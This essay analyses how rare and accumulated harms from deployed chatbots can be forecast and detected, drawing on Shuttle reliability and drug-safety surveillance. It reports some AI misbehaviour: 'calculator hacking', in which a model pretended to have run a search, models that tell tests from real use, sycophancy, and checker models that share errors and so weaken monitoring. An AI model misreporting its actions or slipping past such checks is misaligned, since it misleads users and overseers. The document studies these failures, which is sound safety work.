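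This happened even though the test prompts and the "deployment" prompts came from the same pool. Schwarzer and Niekum show two ways it can happen. The highest scores may curve upward beyond the range of the test, or the test may be too small to include a rare kind of prompt that is much riskier than the rest. In the second case the line describes only the common kinds, so fitting it more carefully won't help. They propose training the model so that its worst scores stay close to the line. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, a game about guarding a password and a simulated maze with traps.

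Other researchers are improving the measurements that go into such forecasts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) combines a more efficient way to estimate each query's risk with a similar forecast for queries outside the test. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates the probability of a single rare event, which could be used in the forecast by Jones and colleagues. Better measurements would make the forecasts more accurate, but researchers would still have to decide which queries belong in the test.

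OpenAI has tried to avoid that choice by testing on real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and had a new model write the next reply. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and compared their predictions with how the models behaved in actual use. Using real conversations also made the tests harder for a model to recognize. A model asked to tell tests from real use labeled at least 98.9 percent of conventional test conversations as tests, but only about 5 percent of real conversations.

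Among kinds of misbehavior whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 84 percent of the time. It was less reliable on exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. Its worst miss was on "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction.

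Replaying old conversations can also miss rare faults. Williams and colleagues note that a simulation of 1 million conversations would be unlikely to include a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. By the formula, the chance is about 10 percent.

### Why a million conversations are not a million trials

The formula assumes independent trials, which suits some machine parts fairly well. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) explains that hardware parts often fail at random, for example when radiation disrupts an electronic component. Engineers can measure how often that happens and plan for it. Software faults are systematic, meaning they have a definite cause in the design and recur under the same conditions until someone changes the design.

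Spare copies protect against random failures but not against systematic ones. If a computer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a flight, the chance that four independent computers all fail is 1 in a trillion. But if the failure comes from a mistake in a program that all four run, they fail together, in what is called a common-cause failure, and the chance is 1 in 1,000 again.

NASA faced this problem with the Shuttle. Its four main computers ran identical flight software and compared their results every few milliseconds, according to the National Academies' *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996). The comparison could catch a broken computer, but a mistake in the software would be the same in all four. NASA's *Space Shuttle Avionics System* gives this as one reason the agency, which had planned no backup, added one that ran a different program on a fifth computer.

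*The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* (Garman, 1981) describes how, about 20 minutes before the Shuttle's planned first launch on April 10, 1981, the crew and technicians could not start the backup software properly alongside the main software. The launch slipped by two days. NASA's *STS-1 Failure to Sync* traces the fault to a change made about a year earlier in what looked like an unrelated part of the software. After that change, switching on the main system during a narrow window of time could leave some of its processing one cycle late. The fault was present at every startup but appeared only when the timing was unlucky, which shows that a systematic fault can look random from outside.

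Hardware can have design faults too, so it differs less from software than this suggests. Every Shuttle booster before the Challenger accident had the same kind of weak joint. Conditions on the day, including the cold on the morning Challenger launched, helped determine when that weakness became fatal. Treating 2 in 135 as a fixed chance on every flight is therefore a simplification.

Assuming that trials are independent is a much bigger simplification for AI releases than for Shuttle flights. Everyone using a given version has the same weights, so if a million people ask the same question, they are mostly repeating one trial. Random word choice adds some variety, but a falsehood the model learned in training will keep recurring.

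Shared faults make failures arrive in clusters, though the average number of failures is still n times p. A fault that averages 100 cases a day might cause none for 99 days and then 10,000 on the hundredth, when a news story prompts people to ask about a subject the model gets badly wrong. A two-week staged rollout would have about an 86 percent chance of missing that day.

Shared faults also reduce what a developer can learn from each conversation. A formula from the statistician Leslie Kish gives the number of independent trials that n related ones are worth:

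n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between trials, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always turn out the same way. With a correlation of only 0.001, a million conversations provide about as much information about the average failure rate as 1,000 independent ones. The real correlation would depend on the fault, but the number of conversations alone can overstate how thoroughly people have tried out a model.

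### Do other companies' models make the same mistakes?

Nobody can read a million conversations a day, so developers increasingly use AI models to check the work of other models. A model from another company might serve the same purpose as the Shuttle's backup software if it makes different mistakes from the model it checks. Recent measurements suggest, however, that models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

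*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. Models from the same company tended to share more errors. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

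The same researchers simulated 20 employers that each picked a model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3 percent if the rankings had been random. Some of those applicants were presumably poor matches, but the rest would gain little from applying to a company that used a different model.

Kish's formula also shows how little a panel of models can add. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one contradicted the other. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so their nine votes were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the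 panel was unanimous, it was wrong about 9 percent of the time.

Comparing models two at a time can understate how often they all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. Every model failed on the same 17, so no system that picks among the models' answers could have got those problems right. The correlations between pairs of models predicted only about eight such failures. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 8 percent.

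Choosing a checker from another company helps less than one might expect. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

A developer choosing one model to check another would often do better to pick the more accurate checker than the more different one. Suppose two models each accept 20 percent of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4 percent. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8 percent, and lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that only to 8.2 percent. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured a correlation of 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, using one method of reading each model's judgment from its internal activity. The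 share of false claims that both models accepted was 9.8 percent for same-family pairs and 8.9 percent for different-family pairs. With another method, the share was slightly higher for different-family pairs, at 8.9 percent compared with 8.4 percent.

These studies mostly used test questions with fixed answers, and the tests themselves may cause some of the overlap. If the official answer to a question is wrong, every model that gets it right will appear to have made the same mistake. Questions also differ in difficulty, although Kohli found that this explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall. Many questions would have to be faulty to explain away the overlap, so a developer should not treat agreement between two models as independent confirmation.

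### Which faults come to light

Mass use best exposes faults that are frequent, visible and immediate. If an update made a chatbot answer one question in 1,000 in the wrong language, 100,000 conversations a day would go wrong, and users would complain within the hour. The developer could identify the pattern from a day of reports. NASA needed years of flights to collect a comparable record of O-ring damage, and nobody analyzed the trend.

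Rare failures are a problem mainly when the harm is severe. A failure that occurs once in 10 billion conversations would happen about every 100 days at full scale, but about once in 27 years in a release to 1 percent of users. The developer can fix a silly answer after someone reports it, but a staged rollout gives no protection against a catastrophe this rare, and the first report would come after the damage.

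Some faults are frequent but hard for users to notice. At the rate OpenAI measured, calculator hacking would occur about 35,000 times in a day with 100 million conversations. A user who received a correct answer would have no reason to suspect that the model had not really run a search. OpenAI could count these cases because its automated graders could read the model's written reasoning, which users do not normally see in full.

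When a fault takes time to cause harm, it can spread before anyone connects it to the model. Suppose a coding assistant adds the same security weakness to 100 programs a day, and attackers first exploit one of them six months later. By then about 18,000 programs have the weakness, and the staged rollout ended long ago with no recorded problems.

Faults that people trigger deliberately fit the formula worst, because an attacker does not choose queries at random. An attacker with a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past a safeguard on each attempt has a 99.3 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 5,000 independent attempts. One who finds a more reliable method needs far fewer attempts and has a strong reason to keep it secret. The certification method that Levy and Perl recommend measures only the model's own errors and excludes deliberate attacks. Millions of ordinary users could have kept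 using Fable 5 without finding the flaw that Amazon's researchers reported.

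## How do small harms add up across users, and who would notice?

Users can report a wrong answer, but they are much less likely to report that a chatbot has made them slightly lonelier or surer of a mistaken belief, because they may not have noticed. Across hundreds of millions of people, such effects could still add up to serious damage without any single event as conspicuous as the Shuttle's two accidents.

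### Counting the extra cases

A simple estimate of accumulated harm is:

N × (r₁ − r₀) × s

Here N is the number of users, r₁ is the share who suffer the effect, r₀ is the share who would have suffered it anyway, and s is how bad each case is.

Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot, and it raises the share of them who have an episode of depression in a given year from 2 percent to 2.01 percent. That makes 50,000 extra episodes, or 12,500 extra years of depression if each lasts three months. But about 10 million users have an episode that year, so the chatbot causes only about 1 in 200 of the episodes, and neither the patients nor their doctors can tell which. A trial would need about 31 million people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

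r₀ is the hardest number to find because a developer can count distressed users but cannot observe how they would have fared without the product.

### What Anthropic found in Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for subtle harm in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude over about a week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. They call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are false, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so the researchers mostly measured potential, meaning that the conversation could have had one of these effects:

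- Reality distortion: in severe cases, the model confirms a delusion, such as a government plot against the user, or invents information.
- Value judgment distortion: the user relies on the model to decide what is right and wrong.
- Action distortion: the user hands over personal decisions, for example by sending a partner messages that the model wrote word for word.

One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the potential for distortion in the rest, from none to severe. For each kind of distortion, between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations showed severe potential. The table scales some results to 100 million conversations a day, the volume Sharma and colleagues also assume.

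| What the researchers measured | Share of conversations | At 100 million a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severe potential for reality distortion | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Severe vulnerability, such as a user in crisis | About 1 in 300 | About 300,000 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 18,000 |

Only the last two rows describe harm that seems to have happened, and their figures are probably too low, since people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never go back and tell it. But the table counts conversations rather than people, and one troubled person can have dozens. The ratings are also rough. More than 95 percent were within one level of a human's rating, but on a four-level scale, an error of one level can confuse moderate with severe. Other companies' models may have quite different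 rates.

The rate also depends on what people use the model for. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the distortions, compared with under 1 percent of conversations about software development, which made up about 40 percent of use. If more people began to confide in a coding tool about their relationships, its overall rate would rise even if the model stayed the same.

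Users gave the affected conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, even when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings fell well below average when users showed signs, often including regret, of having acted against their own values or accepted moral judgments that were not really theirs. People rated the harm badly once they recognized it, so a developer that relies on ratings will tend to miss harm that users don't recognize. OpenAI used this kind of feedback as a training signal for its sycophantic GPT-4o update. Anthropic's own scoring model did somewhat better in a test with 360 prompts written to invite disempowering answers. It didn't favor those answers, but it didn't reliably give them lower scores either.

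### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million. With that many users, the estimates come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week.

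Signs this rare are hard to count, because even a good detector produces many false alarms. Suppose the true rate of psychosis or mania is 0.05 percent, and a detector catches 80 percent of those users while wrongly flagging only 0.03 percent of everyone else. It will flag about 0.07 percent of users, and more than 40 percent of those flags will be false alarms. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved.

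The company also retrained the model, with help from more than 170 clinicians. It estimated that, in actual use, answers that broke its guidelines became 65 percent less common in conversations about severe mental health symptoms and about suicide, and about 80 percent less common where users seemed too attached to the chatbot. On a set of deliberately difficult conversations about severe symptoms, the share of answers that followed the guidelines rose from 27 to 92 percent. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable answers, although they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

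These results show that a developer can quickly patch this sort of behavior once it decides to measure it. OpenAI was grading answers, so we cannot tell from the results how users fared afterwards.

### Would the distress have happened anyway?

The estimates of distress do not show that ChatGPT caused any of it. Any group of 800 million people includes many who are suicidal or psychotic, and some of them will mention it to a chatbot they use every day. A US government survey found that about 1.4 percent of American adults made a suicide plan in 2023. If a period of suicidal planning lasted five or six weeks on average, about 0.15 percent of adults would be in one in any given week, which matches OpenAI's figure. The length is a guess, and ChatGPT's users are not a sample of American adults. But the match shows that OpenAI's figure is compatible with ChatGPT having no effect, and equally compatible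 with it making some people worse and helping others.

To separate these possibilities, researchers need to compare people who use a chatbot with similar people who do not. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the strongest such test so far, reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks, and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked for cheating.

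Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. This is a small change, about a tenth of the typical variation between people. The two-week group also saw more people in person, and some participants described asking friends or relatives for help they would normally have sought from ChatGPT. The two-week group was still less lonely two weeks after the experiment ended. The researchers found no significant effect on emotional state or broader well-being.

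A change this small can matter across a large population. Suppose loneliness follows a bell curve and 10 percent of users count as severely lonely. If everyone's loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations, the share who are severely lonely would drop to about 8.4 percent, or about 1.6 million fewer people in every 100 million.

One trial is limited support for that conclusion. The participants knew which group they were in, and those who abstained for two weeks earned an $80 bonus, which may have influenced their answers. About 26 percent of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14 percent of the two-week group. Everyone in the trial had been willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so people who depend on it heavily were probably missing.

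Studies of other products have found different effects. A 21-day trial with 183 people, summarized in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), compared daily chats with an AI companion to playing word games and found no overall effect on loneliness. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) found that university students given a well-being app called Flourish became less lonely over a semester, and faster than students without it. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which followed users of the companion service Character.AI for about a year, linked sustained companionship to lower well-being, probably because users had less human contact. But only 439 of the 1,182 people who took the first survey took the second, and unhappy people may be more likely to keep an AI companion. On this evidence, chatbots can slightly raise or lower loneliness, depending on the product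 and how people use it.

### Delusions and the limits of experiment

Nobody can ethically run the equivalent trial for delusions, since it would mean assigning people to a chatbot that encouraged delusional thinking. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, instead analyzed 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had shown such thinking. They labeled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion, then tested whether adding the chatbot's earlier messages to the person's own history improved predictions of the person's later messages.

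A model in which the user and the chatbot influenced each other fitted the chat logs far better than one in which the chatbot only echoed the user. The user's influence on the chatbot was strong but faded within a message or two, while the chatbot's influence on the user started weaker but lasted longer. The chatbot's own earlier messages contributed most to keeping a delusion going. Finding that earlier messages predict later ones is weaker evidence of influence than an experiment, because something outside the chat, such as a week without sleep, could drive both the user's messages and the replies. Many of the logs also came from a support group for people who believed AI had harmed them.

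Hospital records cover more people in much less detail. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They identified 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use, or about 1 in 7,700. Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and had triggered new symptoms in a previously healthy person in three.

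Bergson and colleagues say their rate of 0.013 percent "converges" with OpenAI's estimates. The agreement means little, because their rate counts patients whose clinicians happened to write down their chatbot use over more than three years, while OpenAI's estimates count users or messages in a week. Of the 28 cases, 24 came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, but ChatGPT's audience and doctors' awareness of the problem were both growing at the time. Bergson and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot establish causation.

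### What the courts have decided

No court has yet ruled on whether a chatbot caused a user's death. In February 2026 a San Francisco court grouped twelve cases against OpenAI (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. By December there were 33 cases (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). OpenAI disputes the plaintiffs' claim that ChatGPT is a product. It argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would spare the company the stricter liability that applies to makers of defective products.

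Other cases have ended early or are still at a procedural stage. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that a Florida case against the maker of Character.AI settled before the court reached the merits, and that the judge in *Raine v. OpenAI* had not resolved duty, defect or causation. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to halt a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026), but the ruling addressed only whether the case should wait for related ones in state court.

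Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida did so in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. A state can generally sue over a misleading claim without proving that the product caused a particular death, so these cases may depend less on causation.

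Lawsuits are a poor way to find small harms that add up across users. The family of someone who died has a reason to sue and may find a lawyer, but someone whom a chatbot has made a little lonelier has no injury large enough to take to court and probably doesn't suspect they were harmed.

### Who holds the evidence

After a flight, NASA recovered the Shuttle's boosters from the ocean, took the joints apart and measured the damage to the O-rings. NASA had all the evidence, although it neglected the trend.

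With a chatbot, nobody has the whole record. The developer has the conversations but seldom learns what happened to the user, while doctors and relatives see what happened but usually not the conversations. Bergson and colleagues had medical notes without chat logs and called for studies that include both. Sharma and colleagues had conversations but could analyze them only individually, so they could not follow a user from one to the next.

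Outsiders therefore depend on what developers choose to publish. Raicu quotes Steven Adler, who used to lead safety work at OpenAI, warning that companies "will be more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company". Sharma and colleagues' study is a partial exception, because its findings are unflattering to Anthropic. In more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, they found that potential disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not determine why, and researchers elsewhere cannot look at the conversations to find out.

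### How drug regulators look for small risks

Medicine has dealt with this problem for decades. A drug may pass its trials and then, once millions of people take it, turn out to slightly increase the rate of an illness that was already common.

Merck began selling the arthritis painkiller rofecoxib as Vioxx in 1999. In a trial that Bresalier and colleagues reported in 2005, patients taking it had 1.50 heart attacks, strokes or similar events per 100 patients a year, compared with 0.78 for patients taking a placebo. That is 7,200 extra events a year for every million patients. A doctor with 50 patients on the drug would have seen one extra event about every three years, on top of a similar number that would have happened anyway, and could not have noticed the difference. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, and David Graham of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and colleagues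 later estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

A trial in 2000 had already found more heart attacks among patients on rofecoxib than among those on naproxen, another painkiller. Merck suggested that naproxen might be protecting the heart, and the trial could not rule this out because no patients took a placebo. Research on chatbots has had the same gap. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) points out that a 2025 randomized trial by Fang and colleagues compared different ways of using a chatbot, such as text and voice, but had no group that went without one.

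Drug regulators look for side effects in two main ways after a medicine goes on sale. They collect reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and manufacturers, which works well for unusual illnesses because they stand out. They also compare the medical records of people who took the drug with those of people who did not, which can detect small increases in common illnesses. In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a system for making such comparisons with data from insurers and hospitals, so the agency does not have to rely on the manufacturer.

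Something like the first method is beginning to exist for chatbots. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyzes 185 reports of mental health harm. Delusions were clearly present in 102 of them, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Researchers can use reports like these to notice a strange new pattern, but not to learn how common it is, because nobody knows how many people had the same experience and did not report it, or used a chatbot just as heavily without harm.

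The second method barely exists for AI, and some of the obstacles are real. A pill has a fixed formula and dose, whereas a chatbot can change several times a year, and two people using the same version may have completely different experiences. Medical records seldom mention chatbot use, and linking them to private conversations without patients' consent would be a serious intrusion.

Developers have one advantage over drug companies because they already compare new versions with old ones in A/B tests. If they asked volunteers in each group about their mood and friendships over several months, they could measure harm instead of approval. Detecting a rise in depression from 2.0 to 2.1 percent would take about 315,000 people in each group, which is vast for a drug trial but a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users. These tests would show only whether the new version was worse than the old one, so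 researchers would still need trials like Zhao and colleagues' to compare either version with no chatbot.

Drug safety is a closer model for accumulated harm than the Shuttle is, mainly because its methods are built on the assumption that no individual case will prove anything. But these methods can be slow. Rofecoxib stayed on sale for more than four years after the first warning.

### One disaster or many failures

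Pike asks in an essay what AI's Challenger disaster will be, and acknowledges that it might not be a single event. AI could injure people directly, as the Therac-25 radiation machine did in the 1980s when faulty software gave six patients massive overdoses. It could set off a chain of failures in a system such as a power grid, like the chain that led to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979. Or a long series of failures could eventually lead the public to demand action. Pike's example is Ralph Nader's 1965 book about dangerous cars, *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which led Congress to create a federal agency for road safety.

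The cars are the closest match for accumulated harm, but that harm was much easier to see because every fatal crash left a wreck and a police report, and the government could add up the deaths. A public outcry over chatbots would more likely follow the cases that reach court, which are the most tragic ones and may be a small part of the total. Pike argues for acting before any of this happens, partly by applying existing safety standards for medical devices and aircraft software to the AI inside them.

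In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could threaten the survival of humanity or civilization. A decisive risk is an abrupt catastrophe, such as a takeover by an AI system far more capable than people. An accumulative risk builds gradually, as disruptions such as manipulation, economic upheaval and loss of trust weaken society until it collapses under a shock it could once have absorbed.

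Accumulative risk, in Kasirzadeh's sense, involves harms that make one another worse, whereas the formula N × (r₁ − r₀) × s only adds up harms to separate people. Zhao and colleagues' trial offers a very mild example. When participants gave up AI, some turned to friends and colleagues for help, so people outside the experiment got more company too. If nearly everyone relies on AI, each person also loses the visits and questions that others would have brought them, and a trial that measures only its participants will understate the effect. This effect is far smaller than the collapse of a society, which none of the studies of chatbot users comes close to testing. But the studies do suggest that someone watching for accumulative risk should measure effects on communities as well as on users.

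### Benefits add up too

If slight harms matter when multiplied by a billion users, so do slight benefits. A chatbot may explain a diagnosis to someone who was too embarrassed to ask, or keep a desperate person company when nobody else is awake. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, in which 30 volunteered that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. Nobody knows how they would have fared without the app, but the same objection applies to reports of harm, so a critic who accepts those reports has little reason to dismiss the students' accounts.

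A fair count would therefore subtract the same r₀ from both, and what r₀ means depends on the decision. Someone asking whether chatbots have been good for people should compare them with having no chatbots. A developer deciding whether to release a new version should compare it with the version people already have. Suppose a model prevents 2,000 suicidal crises a year and causes 1,000. It does more good than harm, but if a patch could prevent the 1,000 without losing the 2,000, the favorable total doesn't justify leaving the patch out.

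The count should also keep severe harms separate from minor ones. In a single total, a few minutes saved for each of a billion people could outweigh many deaths. Few people would accept that trade, particularly when the people who save time are not the ones who die. Drug regulators consider how serious the illness is, who bears the risk and whether a safer treatment exists, rather than simply adding up harms and benefits. This is why they accept side effects in a cancer drug that they would never allow in a headache pill.

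## Does it matter that many AI risks are not physical?

NASA and drug regulators both deal with physical harm. Many AI risks instead involve a stolen password, a false accusation or a lost job, so methods built around accidents might not carry over.

### What a Shuttle accident left behind

At liftoff the Shuttle carried more than 1,700 metric tons of propellant. In orbit it moved at about 28,000 kilometers an hour, and it had to shed that kinetic energy as heat during reentry. Challenger's crew died during launch, and Columbia's died during reentry.

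NASA knew who was on board, and the crews had volunteered. But astronauts told the Rogers Commission that they had not known about the O-ring damage, so their consent was incomplete. People living under Columbia's path had not agreed to any risk. The debris hit no one, but the Columbia board estimated a 9 to 24 percent chance that it would seriously injure someone on the ground.

The losses of Challenger and Columbia were obvious, and both left wreckage to examine. Divers recovered a part of Challenger's right booster that had a hole burned through it. Searchers in Texas and Louisiana collected about 84,000 pieces of Columbia, which helped investigators trace the damage to the left wing.

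### Applying NASA's criticality categories to a chatbot

NASA ranked the Shuttle's parts by what would happen if they failed, as the Rogers Commission explains in *The Silent Safety Program*, a chapter of its report. The last column of the table lists possible equivalents for a chatbot.

| Category | Meaning at NASA | Possible chatbot equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criticality 1 | Loss of life or vehicle if the part fails | The only filter that blocks instructions for making a nerve agent |
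| Criticality 1R | Loss of life or vehicle if the part and its backup both fail | The same filter, if the model has also learned to refuse |
| Criticality 2 | Loss of the mission if the part fails | The only data center that runs the chatbot |
| Criticality 2R | Loss of the mission if the part and its backup both fail | One of two data centers that can each run it |
| Criticality 3 | Everything else | A setting that makes answers too long |

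Engineers assumed the worst conditions when they assigned each part a criticality category. Any part without a fail-safe design went into Criticality 1, and NASA needed a formal waiver to fly with it.

The system depended on correct labels. The booster's field joint had been classified as Criticality 1 since 1982, but most of the problem reports listed it as 1R, which wrongly suggested that it had a reliable backup. One tracking system still had the wrong label more than five weeks after the Challenger accident.

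An AI developer could make the same mistake by counting a model's training to refuse dangerous requests as a backup for the filter. If the disguised requests that get past the filter also get past the model's training, the two fail together, as the Shuttle's four identically programmed computers could have. In that case, the filter belongs in Criticality 1.

The categories suit parts that have one job, such as a filter or a payment tool, but suit the model itself much less well, because the same fault can be trivial for one person and fatal for another. A wrong drug dose does no harm in a draft of a novel but could kill a patient if a nurse relied on it. Under NASA's worst-case rule, almost any factual error would go into Criticality 1, so the developer would have no way to decide what to fix first.

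NASA also rates each failure separately. If an AI product made users slightly overconfident, that would be Criticality 3 in each conversation, even if it happened to millions of people. Bankruptcy and wrongful accusation would also be Criticality 3, because the higher categories cover only the loss of lives, vehicles and missions.

A model can also be dangerous when nothing in it has failed. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. That rating is based on what a model can do when it works well, while NASA's categories were based on what would happen if a part failed. A developer could use both by first identifying a dangerous ability and then applying NASA's categories to the safeguards that contain it.

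### Four kinds of harm without an accident

| Kind of harm | Who bears the risk | Did they agree to it? | How hard is it to trace to a model? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer intrusion | Organizations and the people whose data they hold | No | Hard, because records of a break-in may not reveal which model the attacker used |
| Fraud and influence campaigns | Victims, voters and people whose voices or faces are copied | No | Often possible for the fake itself, but very hard for its effect on opinion |
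| False or manipulative advice | Users and anyone affected by what they do | Users in part, others not | Possible with a saved conversation, though the user may have acted for other reasons |
| Economic effects | Workers, job applicants and people who depend on benefits | Rarely | Very hard for job losses, easier for a decision about a named person |

AI-assisted intrusion is already common enough for governments to issue warnings. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that it had responded to "numerous incidents" in which attackers used AI agents against government bodies and critical infrastructure. The agents used familiar methods and exploited known weaknesses, but worked faster and attacked more targets. Investigators may struggle to tell an AI-assisted break-in from an ordinary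 one because the methods are the same. Greig (2026) reports in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* that CISA declined to say how many federal agencies were affected.

The most capable models can do far more than speed up routine attacks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run. However, the institute had disabled the models' safeguards, and *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) notes that the network had no human defenders and that a setup error made the attack easier.

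Fraud usually comes to light because money goes missing. In early 2024 a Hong Kong employee of the engineering company Arup paid about $25 million to fraudsters who had used AI to fake senior colleagues on a video call.

Influence campaigns are harder to assess. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in which an AI copy of President Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. Investigators identified the political consultant behind the calls, and federal regulators fined him $6 million, but nobody knows how many people stayed home because of the calls.

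People who ask a chatbot for advice have chosen to use it, but its mistakes may also harm people who have not. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief with court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Their client had not chosen to rely on a chatbot. The error was easy to find because the other side could look up the decisions. A user whom a chatbot has talked into leaving a job has no comparable way to check whether the advice was bad.

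Economic harm is often the hardest to trace. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) expect software to displace some mental work and robots to displace physical work. But an employer who cuts jobs usually has several reasons, and a laid-off worker may never learn whether AI was one of them.

Researchers can trace harm more easily when they have records of a system's decisions about individuals. Kroll and colleagues cite an algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. It treated past spending as a measure of illness, and because hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, it underestimated Black patients' needs. Researchers led by Ziad Obermeyer discovered this in 2019 by comparing the algorithm's scores with patients' health records.

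The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how much harm such decisions can cause. Officials wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, with the help of a risk-scoring system. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) describes families who fell into debt and lost their homes, as well as divorces and suicides. The scoring system was only part of the cause, because harsh rules and officials who did not listen turned suspicions into demands for money.

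### When software has physical effects

Perlo and colleagues write that AI without a body can cause harm, "but not directly in the physical world". That is true if "directly" means without a person or machine in between, but a model's output can affect someone's body after very few steps.

In Utah, Nolla Health's AI system can now prescribe acne treatments. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), adults sign up, and the system uses photographs of their faces and structured medical information to choose from a list of approved treatments. It offers only drugs applied to the skin and does not treat severe acne. The service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026).

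Supervision loosens in three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the system prescribes on its own and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians check only a weekly sample. If the system made a serious mistake for one patient in 1,000, the chance of at least one such mistake would be about 10 percent in the first stage and 39 percent in the second, so both stages could easily pass without one.

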